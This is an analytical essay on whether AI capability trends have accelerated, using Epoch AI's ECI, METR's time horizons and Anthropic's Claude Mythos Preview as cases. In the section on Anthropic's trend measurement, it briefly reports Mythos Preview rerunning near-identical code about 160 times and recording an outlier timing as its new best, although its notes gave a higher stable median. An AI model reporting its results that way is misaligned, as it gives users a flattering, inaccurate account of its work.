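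The separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models jumped to a higher starting level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. Epoch AI checked the ranking by dropping single models, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and counting how often another curve predicted best.

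WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't concentrated on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a break. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have changed as much.

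"Reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The comparison shows roughly when the pace shifted, but it can't separate the effects of those changes.

In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the ECI's pace at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out in mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other line. By June 2026, the gap between the reasoning line and an extension of the other line had grown to about 18 points, with 4.7 from the initial jump and 13.5 from the faster pace.

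These two lines also explain why the hinge put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. If we extend the reasoning line backward, it meets the other line in early February 2024. A hinge has no step, so it can only fit a jump in September by starting the faster slope months earlier. The early date therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

All of these ECI results could shift a little, because they come from scores that predate the index's Bayesian method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 2026.

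### The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have a similar break, or at least look as if they do. The estimated doubling time depends on where the fitted line starts. The first row comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the others from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a new set of tasks:

| First year in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time |
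|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Old | About 7 months |
| 2019 | New (old for the earliest models) | 196 days |
| 2023 | Old | 165 days |
| 2023 | New | 131 days |
| 2024 | New | 89 days |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the two rows also use slightly different sets of models. The rest of the pattern could come from a single break or from smooth acceleration. If there was a single break, the doubling time should shrink as the starting date approaches the break and then stay the same for later starts, whereas with smooth acceleration it should keep shrinking. But each later start leaves fewer models, so an evaluator soon has too few to tell the two apart.

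The original paper had evidence both for and against a break. In a check that left out its shortest tasks, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. That is a weak test for a break, because the longer period includes all of the shorter one. METR also noted that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calls that early evidence of a speed-up speculative, since it came from only six models, but argues that the new tasks confirmed the speed-up. The same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. In Epoch AI's hinge, the break in METR's series falls in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

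The Bayesian reanalysis in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* seems to contradict this, because its four curves described the past about equally well when scored on how well they predicted results left out of the fit. The reanalysis also fitted a fifth curve, which rises to infinity on some future date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the analyst's prior.

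But none of the four curves was a line with a break, and the main analysis used only the new data, which start at about the time of the suspected break. That analysis can therefore test whether progress has kept accelerating since then, but it can't rule out a break. After a METR researcher pointed out that older results were available, the analyst added them. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but the older models produced a visible kink that a smooth curve didn't match well. The analyst thought a line with a break at about the time of o1 looked better on METR's original charts, but didn't fit one because the calculations took too long.

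The task lengths are also uncertain. A statistician who works with METR wrote in the discussion that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The other times were estimates, often rough ones. If the estimates for long tasks were mostly too high, the newest models' horizons would all be too long, and the curve would bend upward even without a real acceleration. The analyst treated all the times as exact and acknowledged that this made the ranges too narrow.

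The breaks in the ECI and METR's horizons may not be independent evidence of the same acceleration. If the two series had independent errors and both had the 38% false alarm rate from the simulation, a second alarm would raise the probability of a real change from 11% to 23%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that both breaks may come from a shared measurement artefact. People write benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests partly reflect whatever those models are becoming good at. The flat WeirdML series is consistent with this objection, but it is just as consistent with real progress concentrated in coding and mathematics.

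### Checks that reduce false alarms

An evaluator who finds a break can repeat the whole search for each past date, using only the scores available then. This shows when the method would first have raised an alarm, whether that alarm lasted, and how many earlier ones did not. Requiring an alarm to last through two or three further releases removes many false alarms but delays detection. Because later results change old ECI scores, the evaluator should also re-estimate the index using only the benchmark results available at each date.

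The next check is to drop one model at a time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed ahead of every other model in Epoch AI's September table for almost a year, so it sits alone at the start of the line for non-reasoning models. If we refit that line to the other nine models, its slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The reasoning models then improved only 1.3 times as fast as the others, instead of 2.2 times. The jump in September 2024 hardly changes, going from 4.7 to 4.9 points.

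That isn't a good reason to discard GPT-4, which really was that far ahead, and the hinge fit that went back to 2021 also found a slower early pace of 8.3 points a year. But the size of the slope change between these two lines depends heavily on this one early model, which makes the evidence for it weaker than the evidence for a jump on the ECI. An evaluator should report both slopes with and without GPT-4.

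Finally, the evaluator can simulate many series that follow a straight trend with no break, using the real series' release dates and the same scatter, including any correlation between neighbouring models. The evaluator then repeats the full search on each one, trying every break date, and counts how many produce a drop in BIC at least as large as the real one. If a fifth of them do, the drop is weak evidence, even if the formula gives a large Bayes factor. Ideally, the simulation starts from benchmark scores, as Ho and colleagues did, because estimating capabilities and picking out the record-holders add noise.

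The same simulations can set the threshold for an alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate from 38% to 5%, but also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%. With a 5% prior, the probability that an alarm is real rises from 11% to 39%. The method then misses four in ten real accelerations, or detects them only after more models have come out.

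## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model reached its score about five months earlier than the trend predicted.

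### How Anthropic measured the trend

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data. A poor link could shift the scores of all Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's, but it should matter less for comparisons between Anthropic's own models.

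Anthropic used only its own models for the trend. It took each model's best score across all thinking and effort settings, and dropped any model that didn't beat its predecessors. It then fitted two straight lines, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

Reporting the best score from several settings biases the result upward. If each setting's score has an independent error of 1 point, the best of two is on average 0.6 points too high and the best of five is 1.2 points too high. This would give newer models that offer more settings a slight advantage over older ones, though in practice the effect is smaller than these figures because the settings' errors are mostly shared. Mythos Preview did something similar when a user asked it to speed up some code. It finished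 with about 160 more runs, mostly of identical code, and recorded one of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

Keeping only record-setting models creates a different problem. If Mythos Preview was an outlier, the next models should fall back to the earlier trend line, but the method ignores any model that scores below the record. The slope ratio therefore can't fall until a later model beats Mythos Preview.

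To get error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars for Mythos Preview were wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. They are probably still too narrow, because the refits share most of their benchmarks and so resemble each other. If the score were a plain average over independent benchmarks, the refits would understate its standard error by a factor of

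√((1 − 0.8) / 0.8) = 0.5

so the bars should be about twice as wide.

Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date to look for earlier false alarms, but the card doesn't report how many there were. In other checks, Anthropic left out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in one part of the card and says in another that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

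### Why one ratio is as high as 4.3

The highest ratio comes from placing the break at Opus 4.6. The slope is 15.7 points a year before the break and 67.4 after it. Only Mythos Preview comes after that break, so the later slope depends on one score and one interval of 61 days:

slope ratio = rise since the break / (old slope × time since the break)

The ratio would have been about 2.9 if Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score 30 days later, and about 8.5 if it had done so 30 days earlier. The announcement date was somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and the company may have announced the model at an earlier stage than usual because it didn't have to prepare it for general release.

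With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Each ratio in the range from 1.86 to 4.3 compares the slopes before and after a different break, so the range is not a margin of error around one estimate. The ratios fall as the break moves back because the same rise is spread over more time. Either a jump at the very end of the series or an outlier would produce this pattern.

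Refitting the index changed the figures within nine days. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the slope as 13.6 and the residual as 5.8, which would make the ratio about 3.6 if the break came at Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also corrected a mistake. AB Statistical Consulting explains in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that the first chart set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, because Anthropic had released two models under that name. Such a mistake can shift or stretch the whole scale, but it can't change the ratio of two slopes, so it doesn't explain the lower ratio.

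### How surprising is a residual of 5.8?

Whether noise could have produced the 5.8 points depends on σ, the typical size of ordinary deviations from the line. Anthropic published its models' earlier scores only as a chart, and the refits give more direct evidence about σ. In June, Anthropic scored Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, or 3.4 after correcting for the overlap between refits. Part of that error raises or lowers all of Anthropic's models together and cancels out in the residual. But real differences between models and the uncertainty of a line fitted to only eight earlier records increase σ. A value between 2 and 4 is plausible, and 1.5 is optimistic.

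The table applies the earlier Bayes factor formula to the residual, with jump sizes that again have a standard deviation of 5 points. It gives the probability of a real jump, leaving artefacts aside:

| Prior | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 94% | 42% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 99% | 78% | 34% | 23% |
| 30% | 99% | 86% | 47% | 34% |

With the 5% base rate and only the April score, a jump is less likely than not for any plausible σ. A higher prior is defensible because Anthropic puts Mythos models in a different class from its Opus models, which suggests it built them in an unusual way. But even with a 30% prior, a jump is more likely than not only if σ is below about 2.9.

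Adding a 10% prior for an artefact changes the result more than most of these choices do. With σ = 2 and a 5% prior for a jump, the probabilities become 29% for no change, 47% for an artefact and 24% for a jump. Since an artefact is now the most likely explanation, the next step is to look at the tests.

### Did the tests produce the jump?

Anthropic says it is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, and that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability benchmarks it already tracked, so it didn't pick them after seeing the score. But a company tends to track the skills it is working on, so its index may rise faster than a neutral one.

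In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. In April, Anthropic reported speed-ups of 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview. It later discovered that the test had run on machines with different processors. When Anthropic repeated the test on a fixed configuration, Opus 4.6 reached 31 times and Mythos Preview 61, so the flaw had hidden part of the difference between the two models.

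The corrected results still don't show a clear jump. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out roughly two months apart, reached 6.6, 16.5, 30.8 and 60.8 times. Each result is between 1.9 and 2.5 times the one before. The step to Mythos Preview is the largest on a linear axis, but it is a factor of 2.0, so on a logarithmic axis it is similar in size to the earlier steps.

In cybersecurity, the difference was much larger. One test gave models a list of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2%. The test also awards half marks for gaining partial control. Mythos Preview earned at least half marks in 86.8% of attempts, and Opus 4.7 did in 35.2%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were about 200 times as high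 as Opus 4.7's when only working attacks counted, but 12 times as high when partial control counted too, so much of the apparent leap comes from counting only full successes.

The 250 attempts also provide less evidence than 250 independent attempts would, because nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and did so unreliably. This is good evidence of an improvement, but a few bugs in one browser aren't enough to show how large it was.

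Epoch AI's cybersecurity index gives a broader picture, and it put a later version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. Epoch AI is an outside organisation, so its index isn't open to the same suspicion as Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. But the index covers only cybersecurity, the field where Mythos Preview stood out most.

Critics saw much less of a jump in general capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the public ECI. Naam used a Claude model to help convert its score to the public scale, and at least one of the older scores on his chart doesn't match the public figure. *How good is Mythos?* gives a lead of one or two months, which is consistent with their view.

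Both sides could be right, because they use different trends. If a company is 4 points behind the industry's leading model and then gains 6 points more than its own trend predicted, it has jumped 6 points, but the industry's record has risen by only 2 points more than expected. The AECI is the right index for judging whether something changed at Anthropic, and the public ECI is better for judging whether AI as a whole advanced faster than expected.

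Time horizons can't settle whether the jump is real. AB Statistical Consulting used the close relationship between AECI scores and METR's earlier measurements to predict a 50% time horizon of 40 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's longest task at the time took humans 30 hours, so METR couldn't test the prediction directly. The prediction also depends on the model's AECI score, so any error in that score carries over.

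### What could have caused a real jump

If the capability did jump, the simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview is a larger model. The jump would still be real, since users of a larger model do get more capability. But the model's size would matter for forecasting, because a company can move to a larger class of model only occasionally, and the next models in the old class should still be on the old trend line.

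Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this account because it was only 1.0 point above the old line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. If a jump had raised all of Anthropic's new models equally, Opus 4.7 should have been about 5 points above the line. With σ = 2, a residual of 1.0 is 3.5 times as probable without such a general jump as with one.

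Anthropic gives a different explanation. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive, though outside reviewers received more information. The two explanations are compatible, because training a larger model successfully can require new research. But they lead to different predictions, because a company can often apply a research advance to its smaller models too, though perhaps not within nine days.

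Mythos Preview could also have been the first result of a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress. The April data can't rule this out, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

### What later models scored

The table extends the old line at 13.6 points a year and compares three forecasts with the scores that Anthropic later reported. They start from Mythos Preview's June score of 158.9, which the table treats as 5.8 points above the line. For the slope change, it uses Anthropic's lowest ratio:

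| Explanation | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level, old pace afterwards | 161.3 | 162.9 | 164.4 |
| Slope change, 1.86 times the old pace | 163.3 | 166.4 | 169.1 |
| Outlier, back to the old line | 155.5 | 157.1 | 158.6 |
| Observed score | 161.3 | 162.1 | 162.0 |

Each observed score is closest to the forecast for a jump. Mythos 5 matches that forecast almost exactly. It gained 2.4 points on Mythos Preview in two months, as expected at the old pace. Anthropic drew the same conclusion, describing the old trend line as "simply shifted up" by the jump at Mythos Preview. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and found the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress.

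The 95% intervals are too wide to settle the question with any single model. They run from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, from 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5, and from 158.2 to 169.0 for Mythos 5.1. The forecast for an outlier is outside the first two intervals but inside the third. The forecast for a slope change is inside the first two and just outside the third. At 3.6 times the old pace, Mythos 5 would have scored about 167, which is above its interval. The intervals are all probably too narrow, so the evidence against an outlier or a modest slope change is weaker than it looks.

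How much the second Mythos model should raise the probability of a jump depends on σ and on how much noise it shares with the first. If both are 5.8 points above the old line and the prior is 5%, the results are:

| σ | After Mythos Preview | After Mythos 5, independent noise | After Mythos 5, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 97% | 72% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 15% |

The correlated column is probably more accurate, because the two models share benchmarks, a fitted line and probably much of their training method. This calculation also treats the Mythos models as a separate class, so it leaves out Opus 4.7.

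Claude Opus 4.8 is further evidence that the jump didn't carry over to the Opus models at first. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic gave it a score of 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers both Opus models on trend. Their scores count against a general rise in the pace of progress and are compatible with the jump coming from a larger model class.

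Anthropic then reported 162.1 for Opus 5, the first Opus model above the old trend line. If Mythos Preview's lead had come from size alone, an Opus model of the usual size should have scored about 157. The higher score suggests that an advance spread to the smaller class, though Opus 5 could also be larger than earlier Opus models or have been trained on a Mythos model's output. Anthropic doesn't see a further change of slope in this result, but calls the picture "not conclusive".

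Opus 5 also caught up with Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for the steps of an attack on software used in the Chrome browser, Opus 4.7 had scored 3.7 and Mythos Preview 9.9. Opus 5 scored 10.1, although Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. If Mythos Preview's score in April had been luck, another model would be unlikely to reach the same level three months later.

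Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, which Anthropic described as roughly on the trend seen since Mythos Preview. The three models from June to September scored within a point of each other, while the old trend line rose by about 3 points. The lead over that line may have been shrinking, or the index may have had too few hard benchmarks to separate the newest models. A shortage of hard benchmarks would also explain why the interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 7 points above its score but only 4 below.

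In August, Anthropic described an unreleased internal model, which it called Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. That score fits a single jump followed by a return to the earlier pace. But he suspects that the index underrates Model 2, because Anthropic built it for internal research and may not have given it the full range of general skills.

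METR's October estimate, that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, suggests a faster pace but doesn't by itself rule out a single jump. A jump in the middle of a period also makes a line fitted through that period steeper. With evenly spaced scores over twelve months, a jump of 5.8 points halfway through raises the fitted slope by 1.5 × 5.8 = 8.7 points a year. The slope would then be 22.3 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one, with no change in the underlying pace, and that ratio is inside METR's interval. The argument for a faster pace therefore depends on the scores of the newest unreleased models.

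A persistent artefact would also have raised all the later AECI scores. The cybersecurity results are strong evidence that something real changed, but they don't show that general capability rose by the full 5.8 points.

### Anthropic's test of a doubling

For its safety policy, Anthropic had to determine whether the model met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also be met by a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the pace, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling that is attributable to AI.

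A capability jump doesn't meet the second condition by itself. At the old pace, Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year. A single jump of 5.8 points would raise one year's gain to 19.4 points, or 1.4 years of progress at the old pace. To double the pace for a year, the jump would have to be 13.6 points. If the extra points came from a larger model or from human research, they wouldn't count as AI speeding up its own development.

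A high score for Mythos Preview reflects work that people and earlier models had already done. If Mythos Preview was speeding up research, the effect would appear in its successors, so the scores of Mythos 5 and later models are more relevant to this threshold than the score that caused the alarm.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff to estimate the effect directly. Their answers suggested that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of research, which also depends on computing power. It thought that doubling the pace would require staff to be about 40 times as productive as without AI, roughly ten times the uplift suggested by the survey.

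These figures can be turned into an estimate by assuming that

pace of progress = productivity^e

where e measures how strongly progress responds to productivity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the pace, e is 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed it up 1.75 times. That makes e about 0.40, and productivity would have to rise only 5.6-fold to double the pace. So whether Mythos Preview was far below the threshold or fairly close to it depends mostly on an exponent that nobody has measured well. The fourfold figure is uncertain too, since it came from an informal, opt-in poll.

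Anthropic treats the trend line as a way to rule out the danger, arguing that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. But AI could speed up research while something else slows it, such as a shortage of computing power or ideas that are harder to find. The overall pace would then stay the same even as AI contributed more and more.

In April, Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold. Its main reason was its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, which suggested that the model was nowhere near able to replace senior researchers. The cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reach the same conclusion. But Anthropic also reported seeing early signs of a possible acceleration, and said its confidence had fallen again since its previous risk reports.
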